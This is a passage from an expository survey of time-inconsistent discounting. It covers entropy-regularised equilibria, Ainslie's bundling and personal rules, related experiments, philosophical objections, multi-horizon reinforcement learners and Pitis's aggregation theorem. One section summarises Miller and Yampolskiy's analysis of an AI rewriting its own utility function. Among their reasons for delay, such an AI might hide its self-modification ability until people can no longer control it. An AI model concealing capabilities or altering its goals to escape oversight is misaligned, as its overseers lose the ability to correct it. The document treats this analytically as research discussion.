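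Researchers often add a small reward for randomness (entropy regularisation). The best response is then to choose each action with probability proportional to e^(score/λ), where λ, the temperature, sets the size of the extra reward. A small change in the scores shifts these probabilities only slightly, whereas without the extra reward it could change the chosen action entirely. This smoothness lets Cao and Wang prove that an equilibrium exists even with infinitely many states and unlimited rewards, under conditions that keep the expected totals finite. As λ shrinks towards zero, some sequence of these equilibria approaches an equilibrium of the original problem, which may still involve randomness.

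A program may fail to reach an equilibrium even when one exists. Cao and Wang prove that policy iteration converges exponentially fast to a unique equilibrium if discounting is strong enough for the chosen λ. They also give an example with no end date in which it fails. The example uses the costs of the chore, the discount function d(t) = 0.5 × 0.99^t + 0.5 × 0.01^t, and a λ of 0.01. If the policy for later selves is to do the chore, leaving it to them has a value of about −3, and the updated policy does the chore now with a probability of only 1%. In the next round that value falls to about −51, so the updated policy does the chore almost certainly, and the value returns to about −3. The only equilibrium has a value of about −4 and a probability of just under one half, but policy iteration keeps alternating between the two extremes.

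A higher temperature λ makes convergence easier but changes the problem more. Cao and Wang bound how much any self could still gain by deviating after a given number of rounds. One part of the bound comes from the extra reward and shrinks as λ falls. The other comes from the unfinished iteration and shrinks as the rounds continue, but more slowly when λ is small.

Low temperatures also magnify errors in what the agent has learned about rewards. Wu (2026), in *Feedback Cycles in Exploratory Equilibria*, shows that this magnification can grow exponentially as the temperature falls, if later selves' tendency towards an action makes earlier selves favour it too. In one of Wu's models, noise in the rewards swamps the initial policy below a certain temperature. This threshold falls roughly in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of observations, so halving it means going from 1,000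 observations to about a million. If later selves' tendency towards an action instead makes earlier selves favour it less, the feedback can dampen errors.

Guo, Huang and Yu (2026) avoid entropy regularisation in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems*. Their program estimates how the agent's selves at different times value the future, and uses the estimate to adjust the reward so that the problem becomes time consistent. It then improves the policy with ordinary methods, updates the estimate for the new policy, and repeats. In two investment problems with known solutions, the program learned policies close to the true equilibrium without being given a model of the market. The results varied more between runs under non-exponential discounting than under exponential discounting. Guo and colleagues prove convergence for the step that updates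 the estimate, but not for the whole procedure.

### An AI that could rewrite its own preferences

Miller and Yampolskiy ask what a highly capable AI with hyperbolic preferences would do about them. They think such preferences are likely. If an AI's utility function emerges unpredictably from its code, they expect it to be inconsistent over time, since most ways of discounting are. If it comes from people, it may inherit their inconsistency. The first argument is weak, because we can't infer which kind of discount function a given design or training process will produce from how many of each kind are possible.

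Unlike a pigeon, such an AI might be able to change its own preferences. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had argued that an AI would usually protect its utility function, because a version of itself with other goals would do less for its present ones. He allowed exceptions when a change would improve how other agents behave, for example by making blackmail pointless. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that an inconsistent AI's later selves are in some ways other agents too. It could replace the weight 1/(1 + t) with

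1/(1 + t + m)

where t is the delay from the present and m is the time since the rewrite. This anchors the curve to the date of the rewrite, so if the agent in the running example does it on day 0, it will still wait for the 100 points on day 4. The rewrite changes the formula, but in doing so it preserves the agent's ranking of rewards on fixed dates, so it fits Omohundro's argument better than it may seem to.

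Rewriting itself serves the agent's present preferences better than any single precommitment. The rewritten agent will pursue the day-0 objective in every situation, including ones nobody foresaw, and will not want to undo the change. An agent bound by a contract would still give up as many as 10 points on day 4 to escape it.

But the argument depends on the agent being sophisticated, because a naive agent sees nothing to fix. The agent must also judge changes to itself by their consequences, which a system that has only learned good actions for familiar situations might not do. If the agent waits until after the middle of day 3, the rewrite locks in its preference for the 60 points instead.

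Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an AI might not rewrite its preferences, at least at first:

- Its creators may have prevented it from doing so.
- It may dislike changing its utility function, or be unable to do so without giving up other goals.
- It may have other ways to bind its later self, such as reducing that self's intelligence or information so that it defers to the earlier plan.
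- It may want to hide its ability to modify itself until people can no longer control it.
- The rewrite may take time that the AI needs for something more urgent.
- It may have no reliable measure of elapsed time.

The first reason is the simplest and needs no assumptions about what the AI wants. Binding a later self by weakening it is risky, as Miller and Yampolskiy acknowledge, because that self may then make bad decisions in situations the earlier one did not foresee. Hiding the ability conflicts with the problem that the rewrite is meant to solve. An AI that postpones the change has to rely on its later selves to carry out the rest of the plan, and it cannot be sure they will while its preferences are still changing. Urgency is a better reason when the delay is only a few nanoseconds, as in Miller and Yampolskiy's example, since preferences would hardly change in that time.

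The problem of measuring time comes from relativity, since clocks that move differently or sit in different gravity can disagree. Suppose an AI rewrites its preferences and then sends a copy of itself on a journey at close to the speed of light. If both later choose between 60 points now and 100 a day later, the original will wait if more than half a day has passed on its clock since the rewrite, while the copy will take the 60 if less than half a day has passed on its own.

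## Bundled choices and bargaining between successive selves

People often resist an available temptation without a contract, a penalty or any other outside device. Ainslie explains this willpower with the same discount curve that produces the temptation. In his account, a person comes to see the present choice as evidence of how they will make similar choices later, so the rewards they expect from the whole series depend on it. Treating one choice as settling a series is called bundling.

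### Adding up a series

Suppose the agent in the running example gets the same offer every four days: 60 points at once, or 100 points a day later. Taken alone, today's choice favours the 60, because the hyperbolic agent with k = 1 values the 100 points at only 50. Now suppose that today's choice also settles the next three. The 60-point rewards would arrive after 0, 4, 8 and 12 days, and the 100-point rewards after 1, 5, 9 and 13. The agent values the two series at

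60 × (1 + 1/5 + 1/9 + 1/13) = 83.3

100 × (1/2 + 1/6 + 1/10 + 1/14) = 83.8

so it waits. Waiting today still loses 10 points. But seen from today, waiting on the next three occasions gains 4.7, 3.3 and 2.5 points, which add up to 10.5.

| Choices settled together | Hyperbolic agent: 60 each time | Hyperbolic agent: 100 each time | Exponential agent: 60 each time | Exponential agent: 100 each time |
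|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| 2 | 72 | 66.7 | 63.8 | 53.1 |
| 3 | 78.7 | 76.7 | 64.0 | 53.3 |
| 4 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 64.0 | 53.3 |
| 10 | 97.6 | 106.7 | 64.0 | 53.3 |

Bundling never changes an exponential agent's ranking. Both rewards in the second pair are worth γ⁴ times their counterparts in the first, both in the third are worth γ⁸ times, and so on, so both totals grow by the same factor. With γ = 0.5, the 60s are worth 1.2 times as much as the 100s however long the series is.

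Ainslie argues that the quasi-hyperbolic function predicts this effect so weakly that the function almost contradicts it. Whether this is true depends on δ. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, a series of three choices is enough to make waiting better, with a total value of 93.9 against 92.6 for not waiting. With δ = 0.7, waiting loses 25 points on today's choice, and waiting on every later choice in an endless series would gain only 1.6. An agent with such a curve must therefore already be patient about distant rewards before bundling can help it. Ainslie thinks people have to learn that patience, so a theory of willpower cannot assume it.

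### Reading one's own choices

In everyday life nothing forces later choices to match today's. The agent's preferred plan is to take the 60 points now and wait on the next three occasions. It values this plan at 93.8, more than either uniform series. Four days later it would again prefer to take the points immediately and wait on later occasions. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe a smoker who reasons forty times a day that one more cigarette won't hurt. A resolution to stop tomorrow does not by itself change today's calculation.

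Ainslie's solution is that people are unsure what they will do later, and predict it partly from what they see themselves do now. Suppose the agent expects to wait on all three later occasions with probability p if it waits today, and with probability q if it takes the 60. Otherwise it expects to take the 60 each time. Waiting today is then worthwhile if

(p − q) × 10.5 > 10

so p has to exceed q by about 95 percentage points. If nine later choices are at stake instead of three, a difference of 52 points is enough. A long series can therefore support restraint even when one choice is only moderate evidence about the rest.

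Ainslie illustrates the role of prediction with a thought experiment by his collaborator John Monterosso. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette. An angel tells the smoker that they will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever they do now. Holding out seems pointless. If the angel instead promises that they will never smoke again after today, one cigarette seems harmless. In both cases the present choice doesn't change the chance of smoking later (p equals q), so the smoker has no reason to abstain. Abstaining seems worth the effort only while the future is in doubt, so Ainslie concludes that the present choice matters as a precedent.

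### Personal rules and the damage from a lapse

A personal rule in Ainslie's sense, such as "no drinking on weekdays", defines which choices count as keeping to a plan and which count as breaking it. He compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. When the same players meet repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can keep them cooperating.

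A later self cannot punish an earlier one for breaking the rule, but it will have less confidence that the rule will last, and so less reason to make a sacrifice for it. Ainslie writes that a recovering alcoholic avoids a single drink because it would immediately make future sobriety less credible. An alcoholic who doesn't expect to stay sober in the future has little reason to stay sober tonight.

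The running example shows why one lapse can do so much harm. Suppose the offers continue for ever. If every later self will take the 60 regardless, waiting today loses 10 points and gains nothing, so today's self takes the 60 too. But if every later self will wait as long as nobody has lapsed, and take the 60 for ever after a lapse, today's self does better to wait. Both patterns are equilibrium policies, and a single lapse moves the agent from the second, better one to the first. The lapse gains the agent 10 points today but loses it 19, as valued today, over the next nine offers alone.

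This arrangement breaks down if the agent knows which offer is the last. It will then take the 60 at that offer, because no later reward is at stake. A sophisticated agent foresees this, so it has no reason to hold out at the previous offer either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. The arrangement also has trouble with forgiveness. After a lapse, the next self would gain by declaring a fresh start, but an agent that can count on fresh starts has no reason to avoid lapses. Ainslie's account therefore depends on people being somewhat uncertain about themselves, and he accepts that it cannot derive a unique choice from a person's incentives.

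In a 2002 experiment, Monterosso and colleagues studied the effect of lapses by having people play a repeated two-person prisoner's dilemma at computer terminals and giving them false reports of their partner's moves. Defections damaged cooperation more, and for longer, than cooperative moves repaired it. The experiment did not test whether people respond to their own lapses in the same way.

A rule also needs a line that is hard to redraw. Someone who wants to drink on New Year's Eve can argue that the day is an exception, but they could argue the same about birthdays, and then about Saturdays. Ainslie thinks total abstinence is easier to defend because it allows no such exceptions. He reports that most smokers eventually quit for good, as do about half of alcoholics, while only 5% of overweight dieters achieve lasting weight loss. Dieters have to eat something, so they have no equally clear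 line. This comparison is suggestive at best, since the body may also resist weight loss in ways unrelated to rules.

Some exceptions do little harm. Ainslie discusses the economist Richard Thaler, who won $300 in a football lottery and found it absurd to invest the money for a slightly higher lifetime income. According to Ainslie, Thaler could spend the windfall freely because it was rare, so spending it set no precedent for his ordinary income.

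In *Breakdown of Will*, Ainslie argues that rigid rules have drawbacks. A choice can matter more as a precedent than for its own sake, so that a miser goes on saving long after the money has stopped being useful. Because a lapse is so damaging, people are motivated not to notice one. After a lapse they can't ignore, they may give up on self-control in that whole area of life. Rules also lead people to favour what they can count, such as calories or dollars, over rewards that are harder to measure.

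A hyperbolic discounter can even adopt a rule to value delayed rewards exponentially. Ainslie suggests that people do this with money, which would explain why some make financial choices as a banker would. But the agent can follow such a rule only if the temptation to break it stays manageable. In the running example, a rule to discount by 1% a day would require the agent to wait a day for 61 points instead of taking 60 now. The agent values waiting 29.5 points less today, and bundling ten such choices would increase the difference to 32.5.

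### Experiments on bundling

In 2003, Ainslie and Monterosso tested whether bundling choices makes rats more likely to choose a larger, later reward. Eight rats chose between a small amount of sugar water at once and a larger amount three seconds later. In one condition they chose on every trial, and in the other each choice applied to three trials in a row. When the two options were close in value, the rats chose the larger amount more often if one choice covered three trials. Cultural norms cannot explain this result, which supports the claim that delayed rewards add up hyperbolically. But the experimenters did the bundling, so the study does not test whether an animal can bundle its own choices.

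Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello came closer to testing self-prediction in 2001. They first found the smallest immediate sum that each student preferred to a larger, later one, and then offered the student that same choice five times, some days apart. Some students expected to choose separately each time. Others had to make all five choices at the start, and many more of them chose the larger, later sums. A third group expected to choose separately but read that their present choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time. Their patience fell between that of the other two groups. The experimenters found the same pattern with slices of pizza.

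Hofmeyr and colleagues (2010) ran a similar experiment with students, half of whom were smokers. The choice, repeated every two weeks, was between a smaller sum in one day and a larger sum in ten days. The smokers became more patient when they had to decide on the whole series at once, and also when the experimenters suggested that their present choice predicted their later ones.

Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues (2018) criticise both studies in *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?*. Kirby and Guastello told students that they would choose again later but never asked them to. The suggestion about prediction also gave away the hypothesis, so students may have tried to behave as the experimenters expected. The study did not rule out the magnitude effect either, since the larger stakes could have made students more patient when they settled five choices together. Hofmeyr and colleagues set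 each offer according to the student's earlier answers, which could have given students a reason to misreport their preferences.

Ainslie and colleagues recruited 230 students for their own experiment. Each student made 70 decisions between a sum of $10 to $300 and a larger sum 28 days later, and had a chance of receiving the money from one decision. Some students saw one pair of sums at a time, with the earlier payment due that day, the next day or after 35 days. Others saw two or three pairs together, spaced 35 days apart. Some of these students could choose differently in each pair, while others had to make the same choice in all of them.

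The researchers fitted a statistical model that divides choices between an exponential and a hyperbolic curve. The exponential curve accounted for 29.5% of choices for single pairs and 73.7% for series (p = 0.021), and its share was higher for series of three than of two. Students who could mix their choices chose almost the same way in the early and late pairs. Ainslie and colleagues call this the first properly controlled observation of bundling in people.

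The students became more consistent but not clearly more patient. Their estimated discount rates were higher in the series than in the single pairs, though not significantly, whereas by the logic of the running example bundling should favor the larger reward. The students also made all their decisions in one sitting, so they never had to keep to a rule when a later payment became immediate. Some may simply have repeated their first answer across the row. The suggestion used by Kirby and Guastello remains the more direct test of self-prediction, despite its flaws.

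Ainslie admits that direct evidence is hard to get, because the process depends on how people interpret their own choices. Bulley and Schacter (2022) find his account compelling overall but object that it leaves the mental processes behind self-prediction ambiguous. They want psychologists to specify mechanisms that experiments can test.

### Prediction without causation

The main philosophical objection, associated with Michael Bratman, is that a present choice may predict later ones without causing them. A person with a strong will tends to hold out both today and next week, so holding out today would be a sign that they will hold out next week, but would not help them do so. On this view, taking the 60 points is still the better choice, because it gains 10 points today and changes nothing later.

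*Strength of Will* (Holton, 2009), a set of lecture notes, compares this reasoning with Newcomb's problem. A billionaire who predicts people's choices with 99.9% accuracy offers you box A alone or boxes A and B together. Box B contains $1,000. Box A contains $1 million if the billionaire predicted last night that you would take only that box, and otherwise nothing. People who take one box nearly always end up richer. Yet the contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking only box A, whatever box A contains. Holding out because it is a good sign looks like taking one box because it is a good sign.

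Ainslie replies that the later choices are not yet fixed, and that today's choice helps to determine them. When tomorrow's self decides whether restraint is worthwhile, it will look back at what today's self did. Ainslie and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to jog in the wind and rain. Staying in bed makes it harder for her to believe that she will keep fit, which gives her less reason to jog tomorrow. Her prediction therefore helps to cause what she predicts. In *Can Thought Experiments Prove Anything About the Will?*, Ainslie (2007) tests this account using Newcomb's problem, among others.

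Holton also contrasts refraining from smoking with a 1984 experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky, in which people kept their hands in cold water for longer if they believed that this indicated a strong heart. Their effort could not strengthen their hearts, and it made their endurance a less reliable sign of a strong heart. But someone who refrains from smoking in order to see themselves as able to refrain really is refraining, so the behaviour is not evidence of a separate condition that it leaves unchanged.

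The reply works for someone whose later selves do treat today's choice as a precedent. It gives no one else a reason to start doing so, because a person who expects later selves to ignore today's choice may be equally right. The philosopher Natalie Gold argues that in a decision theory with only a series of momentary agents, the earlier ones can try to influence the later ones, but there is no rational way to exert willpower. She proposes treating the person as a team that exists over time, so that each momentary agent can ask what the team should do instead of what would be best for itself.

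### Resolutions with authority of their own

Bratman, Holton and Edward McClennen argue instead that a person can hold out because they have already decided to. The plan itself matters, regardless of what the present choice reveals about later ones.

In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) imagines someone who likes wine with dinner but wants to work afterwards. This person prefers a pattern of one glass to a pattern of two, but at the table they briefly prefer a second glass "just this once". Bratman gives two arguments that it can be rational to keep to a one-glass policy anyway.

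One argument for favoring a person's general policies over their momentary preferences is that the policies hold together projects that last months or years. A preference about a single drink on a single evening does not do this, so the policy better represents where the person stands.

The other starts from the usefulness of stable plans, which creates a presumption in favour of keeping them. A clear present preference normally overrides that presumption, and Bratman thinks it would be "policy worship" to deny this. But the diner knows that they would later regret the second glass and be glad to have refused it, and this knowledge can prevent the present preference from overriding the presumption.

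In his notes, Holton tests the condition about regret on Yuri, who loves both Tonia and Lara and keeps switching his commitment from one to the other. It would clearly be rational for him to settle on one of them. But if he is naturally contented, he won't regret whichever life he ends up with, so the condition doesn't explain why he should stick to a choice. Holton also considers a stronger view, on which the preferences a person had when making a resolution override the later ones. He worries that this makes the person too much like a machine locked into a plan.

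In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton defines strength of will as success in persisting with one's resolutions. For him, a resolution combines an intention to do something with a second intention not to let temptation change the first. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first.

Ainslie has a similar complaint about Bratman and McClennen. He takes them to say that people keep their plans by not reconsidering them, which leaves out anyone who faces a temptation, reconsiders and still refuses. Bratman's 2005 essay does address that case, since the diner reconsiders and keeps to one glass. But it explains why refusing would be rational, while Ainslie wants to know what moves the person to refuse.

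On day 4, the hyperbolic agent stands to gain 10 points, after discounting, by taking the 60. If regret counts as a negative reward and comes a day later, it has to be as bad as losing 20 points to cancel that gain. Bratman, however, thinks regret disqualifies the preference for giving in, rather than being weighed against it. An agent that always takes the option with the highest discounted reward cannot disqualify a preference, so it could follow Bratman's advice only if its designer gave it another rule for choosing.

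## Agents that learn values over several horizons at once

A multi-horizon agent estimates the value of the same rewards under several discount factors at once, using a separate exponential learner for each. Averaging the learners' estimates can make the agent as a whole discount hyperbolically. Replacing the exponential discount factor in an ordinary learning program with a hyperbolic one fails, because the discount curve starts again at every step. The multi-horizon agent may change how it ranks two rewards as time passes, even though each learner's ranking stays the same.

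### Why the curve restarts at every step

These programs use temporal-difference learning. After moving from state s to state s′ and receiving a reward r, the program updates its estimate for s:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The part in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the program's latest estimate of the value of s and its previous one. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves.

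With k = 1, the hyperbolic weight for a one-day delay is 1/2. If a programmer replaces γ with 1/2, the value is correct for a one-day delay, but the update halves it again for each further day. After five one-day steps, 100 points are worth 3.1 instead of 16.7. The program has become the exponential agent of the running example, which prefers the 60 points on both days. Treating the five days as one step would give the correct factor of 1/6, but the agent's preferences would then depend on how the program happened to divide time into states.

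Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, simulated the same wait both as one state lasting ten steps and as ten states lasting one step each.

| Design | One long state | Ten short states |
|---|---|---|
| One hyperbolic learner | Hyperbolic | Exponential |
| One exponential learner | Exponential | Exponential |
| Many exponential learners with shared values | Hyperbolic | Exponential |
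| Many exponential learners, each with its own values | Hyperbolic | Hyperbolic |

Learners that share their values have only one estimate for each state. Their discount factors average 1/2, so each step halves that estimate, however long the wait has been. When each learner has its own values, it applies its own discount factor at every step, and the agent averages the results only when it chooses.

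Kurth-Nelson and Redish consider it an open question whether real subjects discount more when a wait has more parts. Read's experiments on subadditive discounting suggest that people sometimes do. A single hyperbolic learner would show the same pattern, since it would give a reward a weight of 1/4 after two one-day steps but 1/3 after one two-day step.

### A hyperbola made of exponentials

The average of γ^t over all discount factors between 0 and 1 is

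∫₀¹ γ^t dγ = 1/(1 + t)

which is the hyperbolic discount function with k = 1. For other values of k, Fedus and colleagues give the discount factors unequal weights:

∫₀¹ w(γ) γ^t dγ = 1/(1 + kt), where w(γ) = (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1)

This weighted average is the same as Sozou's average over unknown hazard rates, with γ in place of e^(−λ). If the agent as a whole is to discount slowly, most of the weight must go to learners with discount factors close to 1. With k = 0.05, for example, half of the weight goes to discount factors above 0.966.

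The shape of the discount curve depends on the weights. Two learners are enough to produce the quasi-hyperbolic function. One has discount factor δ and weight β, and the other counts only immediate rewards and has weight 1 − β.

Using several learners with different discount factors preserves information about timing that a single learner's estimate can lose. With γ = 0.5, 4 points now and 8 points tomorrow both have a value of 4. A second learner with γ = 0.9 values them at 4 and 7.2, so the two learners' estimates together distinguish the rewards. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, tested this in a simulated maze. They trained a network to calculate a cue's hyperbolic value from a program's learned values. The network could do so reliably when the program had learned with discount factors of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99, but not when it had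 used only one discount factor.

A real program has a limited number of learners, so it can only approximate the hyperbola. Ten learners with discount factors of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 would value the running example's rewards at 11.9 and 16.5 points on day 0, close to the exact 12 and 16.7. Their joint preference would reverse by day 4. But at a delay of 100 days, their average weight is 0.0006 instead of the exact 0.0099. At that delay, only the learner with a discount factor of 0.95 gives the reward any noticeable weight, so the joint curve is almost exponential.

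### Learners that vote

Kurth-Nelson and Redish call their learners micro-agents. Each has a discount factor drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its own values for every state. The whole agent adds up the learners' values for each action and picks an action with a probability proportional to its total. A learner therefore has more influence on the choice when its values are larger.

The researchers tested the agent with a procedure that Mazur had used on animals. The agent chose between two levers, one giving a small reward and the other a large one. The researchers fixed the delay of one reward and varied the other delay until the agent chose both levers equally often. To keep an exponential agent indifferent, a day added to one delay must be matched by a day added to the other. A hyperbolic agent with k = 1 is indifferent between 60 points after D days and 100 points after 1.67D + 0.67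 days, so each day added to the smaller reward's delay must be matched by 1.67 days added to the larger reward's, which is the ratio of the rewards. The simulated agent matched this ratio. With 200 learners, a hyperbola fitted its discounting almost perfectly. When the researchers included more patient learners, the agent discounted more slowly.

*A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making* compares a model made up of many learners with three other temporal-difference models of hyperbolic discounting. The agent first chose between a state that offered both a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one, and a state that offered only the larger, later reward. Only the model with many learners precommitted by choosing the second state. According to Kurth-Nelson and Redish, the other three discounted hyperbolically only in special cases, such as across a single step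 or when there were no choices to make.

In the running example, suppose that on day 0 the agent can remove the 60-point option from the choice it will face on day 4. If the curve restarts on day 4, the 100 points are worth 50 on that day and a fifth of that on day 0, which is 10. The 60 points are worth 12 on day 0, so the agent sees no reason to remove them. With an average of exponentials, the curve does not restart, so the 100 points are worth 16.7 on day 0 and the agent favours removing the 60-point option.

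An agent that chooses at random, in proportion to value, only tends to do this. On day 4 it would take the 60 points 55% of the time, so keeping both options is worth 14.1 points on day 0. It would therefore choose the commitment 54% of the time.

The agent learns this from experience and does not predict that its preference will change, which may also be true of Ainslie's pigeons.

Precommitment depends heavily on the most patient learners, because they supply most of the weight at long delays. If the learners' discount factors were spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, then on day 0 the agent would prefer the 100 points only if that maximum was above 0.72. Otherwise it would favour the 60 points throughout and have no reason to commit. Kurth-Nelson and Redish found similar sensitivity when they applied their model to the measured discount curves of two people. The best-fitting hyperbolas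 were almost identical, but the model predicted that one person would favour a commitment and the other would avoid it. Nobody tested these predictions by offering the two people a commitment.

### Hyperbolic discounting in a deep-learning agent

In 2019, Fedus and colleagues applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network estimates the values. Their network processes the state once and produces a separate set of action values for each discount factor. A weighted sum of these sets gives the hyperbolic values.

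They first tested the method in Pathworld, a small environment in which the agent chooses a path and follows it to the end. Path i has i² steps and a reward of i. The agent trained without danger, but during testing it could die at every step. The hazard rate for each episode was drawn from an exponential distribution with k = 0.05, so path i was worth i/(1 + 0.05i²) on average.

The agent's value estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount factor. A discount factor of 0.975 was enough to pick the best path, but it gave inaccurate values for the others. For example, a reward of 10 after 100 steps is worth 1.67, but discounting with this factor gives only 0.80.

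The method performed much worse when the agent's assumptions about the hazard were wrong. The error was 0.493 when the agent's k was twice the true value and 0.814 when it was half. When the hazards came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the error was 0.235, against 0.266 for γ = 0.975. Fedus and colleagues conclude that hyperbolic discounting is preferable even when the agent's prior is wrong, but the margins are small, and the best single discount factor had a lower error when k was half the true value.

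Pathworld also cannot show a preference reversal. The agent makes one decision at the start and never gets a chance to reconsider it.

The researchers then added the method to Rainbow, a strong agent for Atari video games. The hyperbolic version scored higher than the original in 14 of 19 games, with three training runs per game. To find out why, they built a second version that learned values for the same set of discount factors but acted on only one of them. It did nearly as well, so the improvement seems to come from learning over many horizons, probably because the extra predictions give the network a more useful description of the game. Across all 60 games, the second version scored higher than Rainbow in 39, lower in 18 and the same in three. Some of the differences were very large. In Seaquest it scored about 65,000 to Rainbow's 11,800, while in Private Eye it scored about 900 to Rainbow's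 21,600.

The Atari comparison is weak evidence about whether acting hyperbolically is useful, because the two versions discounted so similarly. Fedus and colleagues list settings of k = 0.01 and a maximum discount factor of 0.99. Leaving out the learners above that maximum changes the curve from 1/(1 + 0.01t) to roughly 0.99^t/(1 + 0.01t). The discount factor for each further step then rises only from about 0.98 to 0.99. Atari games also lack the kind of unknown, persistent hazard to which hyperbolic discounting would be the right response.

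### Which later action each learner assumes

Fedus and colleagues prove that the weighted sum of exponential values equals the hyperbolic value of a policy, provided that all the learners evaluate that policy. But they train each learner by standard Q-learning, which calculates values as if the agent will next take the action with the highest value for that learner. This action may differ between learners with different discount factors, and the agent can take only one.

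Suppose the agent has learners with every discount factor γ between 0 and 1, equally weighted, and on day 0 it can remove the 60-point option. If that option is still available on day 4, the agent as a whole will take it. Learners with γ above 0.6 would choose the 100 points, and the rest would choose the 60.

| What each learner assumes about day 4 | Value on day 0 of keeping both options | Value on day 0 of leaving only the 100 points | Choice on day 0 |
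|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the 60 points, as it really will | 12 | 16.7 | Removes the 60 points |
| The agent takes whatever this learner prefers | 16.8 | 16.7 | Keeps both options |

No course of action is worth 16.8 points. The figure appears because patient learners calculate values as if the agent will get the 100 points, while impatient ones calculate them as if it will get the 60. An agent that relied on this figure would keep both options and then take the 60 points on day 4, as a naive agent would.

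Kurth-Nelson and Redish avoid this problem because their learners all update their values using the action that the whole agent took. With enough experience of a situation, their agent correctly values its own later behaviour, even if that behaviour is inconsistent. The problem cannot arise in Pathworld, because the agent makes only one choice.

### Consistent learners and an inconsistent agent

Two learners are enough to produce a preference reversal, for example when one has γ = 0.9, the other has γ = 0.1, and the agent acts on the average of their values.

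| Learner | 60 points, seen from day 0 | 100 points, seen from day 0 | 60 points, seen from day 4 | 100 points, seen from day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 39.4 | 59.0 | 60 | 90 |
| γ = 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 60 | 10 |
| Average | 19.7 | 29.5 | 60 | 50 |

The patient learner always prefers the 100 points, and the impatient one always prefers the 60. On day 0 the impatient learner values both rewards at almost nothing, so its preference hardly affects the average. By day 4 its value for the 60 points is 50 higher than its value for the 100, which outweighs the patient learner's difference of 30 in favor of the 100. The average now favors the 60 because the impatient learner's values have grown much faster. The couple who averaged their valuations in an earlier example changed their plan for the same reason.

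Averaging the learners' values can produce a preference reversal only if the learners disagree about which reward is better. If they all value the same reward more highly, that reward also has the higher average value under any positive weights, and this remains true as the rewards approach.

The reversal also depends on adding up the sizes of the learners' values. If each learner instead had one vote, however much its values for the two rewards differed, the majority would never change its choice between two rewards on fixed dates, because no single learner does. With discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, 60% of learners would vote for the 60 points on both days. In choices between single rewards, the majority choice is always the median learner's choice. The median learner here has γ = 0.5, so this agent would choose exactly as the exponential agent in the running example does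 and would no longer discount hyperbolically.

### Work, play and an impossibility theorem

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) examines agents that discount different objectives at different rates. In its example, a person chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of γ = 0.5, while a day of work is worth 0.3 and has γ = 0.9. Both values are on the same scale, and the value of a plan is the sum of its discounted work and play.

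| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

Today, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. Tomorrow's play is worth 0.25 today, and tomorrow's work is worth 0.27. The best plan is therefore to play today and work from tomorrow on. But the person makes the same calculation each day and so plays every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

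The different discount factors cause the trouble. If the person discounted work and play at the same rate, they would plan to play every day and do so, because 0.5 is more than 0.3.

Pitis proves that no way of combining objectives can satisfy all of the following conditions:

- Rational choice under uncertainty: each objective, and the combination, meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions.
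- Dynamic consistency: each objective, and the combination, ranks two ways of continuing after the next step the same way before that step as after it.
- Pareto indifference: if every objective is indifferent between two prospects, so is the combination.
- Unrestricted domain: the method works for any objectives that are individually rational and consistent, including ones with different discount factors.
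- Sensitivity: every objective can make a difference to the combined ranking.

The proof also assumes that there are at least three policies, none of which is just a random mixture of the other two.

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that, under the conditions on rational choice and Pareto indifference, the combined value must be a weighted sum of the objectives' values, plus a constant. Rational choice and dynamic consistency together imply that the combined value satisfies a Bellman equation with its own discount factor.

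These two results conflict because the combination would need two different discount factors, and it can have only one. If two plans starting tomorrow are equally good for work but one is better for play by 1 point, and play has a weight of w, their combined values differ by w tomorrow. Seen from today, the difference in play is 0.5 points, so the combined values differ by 0.5w and the combination must have a discount factor of 0.5. By the same reasoning, two plans that are equally good for play but differ in work require a discount factor of 0.9.

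To escape the contradiction, a designer has to give something up. Requiring all objectives to share a discount factor avoids the problem, but the method then no longer covers every case. An agent that learns values over many horizons but acts on only one, like the second Atari agent, gives up sensitivity, because the other horizons do not directly affect its choices. An agent that acts on a fixed average of those values gives up dynamic consistency.

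Pitis prefers to drop the framework's unlisted assumption that the agent's preferences depend only on its present state and not on how it got there. If the agent remembers the past, it can multiply each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after every step. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Today's play is now worth 0.25 and today's work 0.27, so the person works, as planned. The next day the figures are 0.125 and 0.243. The agent has to store only one extra number for each objective.

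The same change would keep both the agent with two learners and the couple who averaged their valuations consistent. The anchored agent of Moghimi and colleagues also updates its weights this way. Pitis's theorem does not determine which discount factor the combination should have, which he leaves as a normative question.

An agent that remembers its original weights is permanently governed by its first day's preferences. Pitis thinks this is a strong argument against using dynamic consistency to settle policy over long periods, because people change and later generations should not be bound by their ancestors' preferences. He therefore proposes a compromise, historical discounting, in which the agent updates its weights as before but also moves them part of the way towards its current preferences at every step. A parameter η sets how much of the past it keeps.

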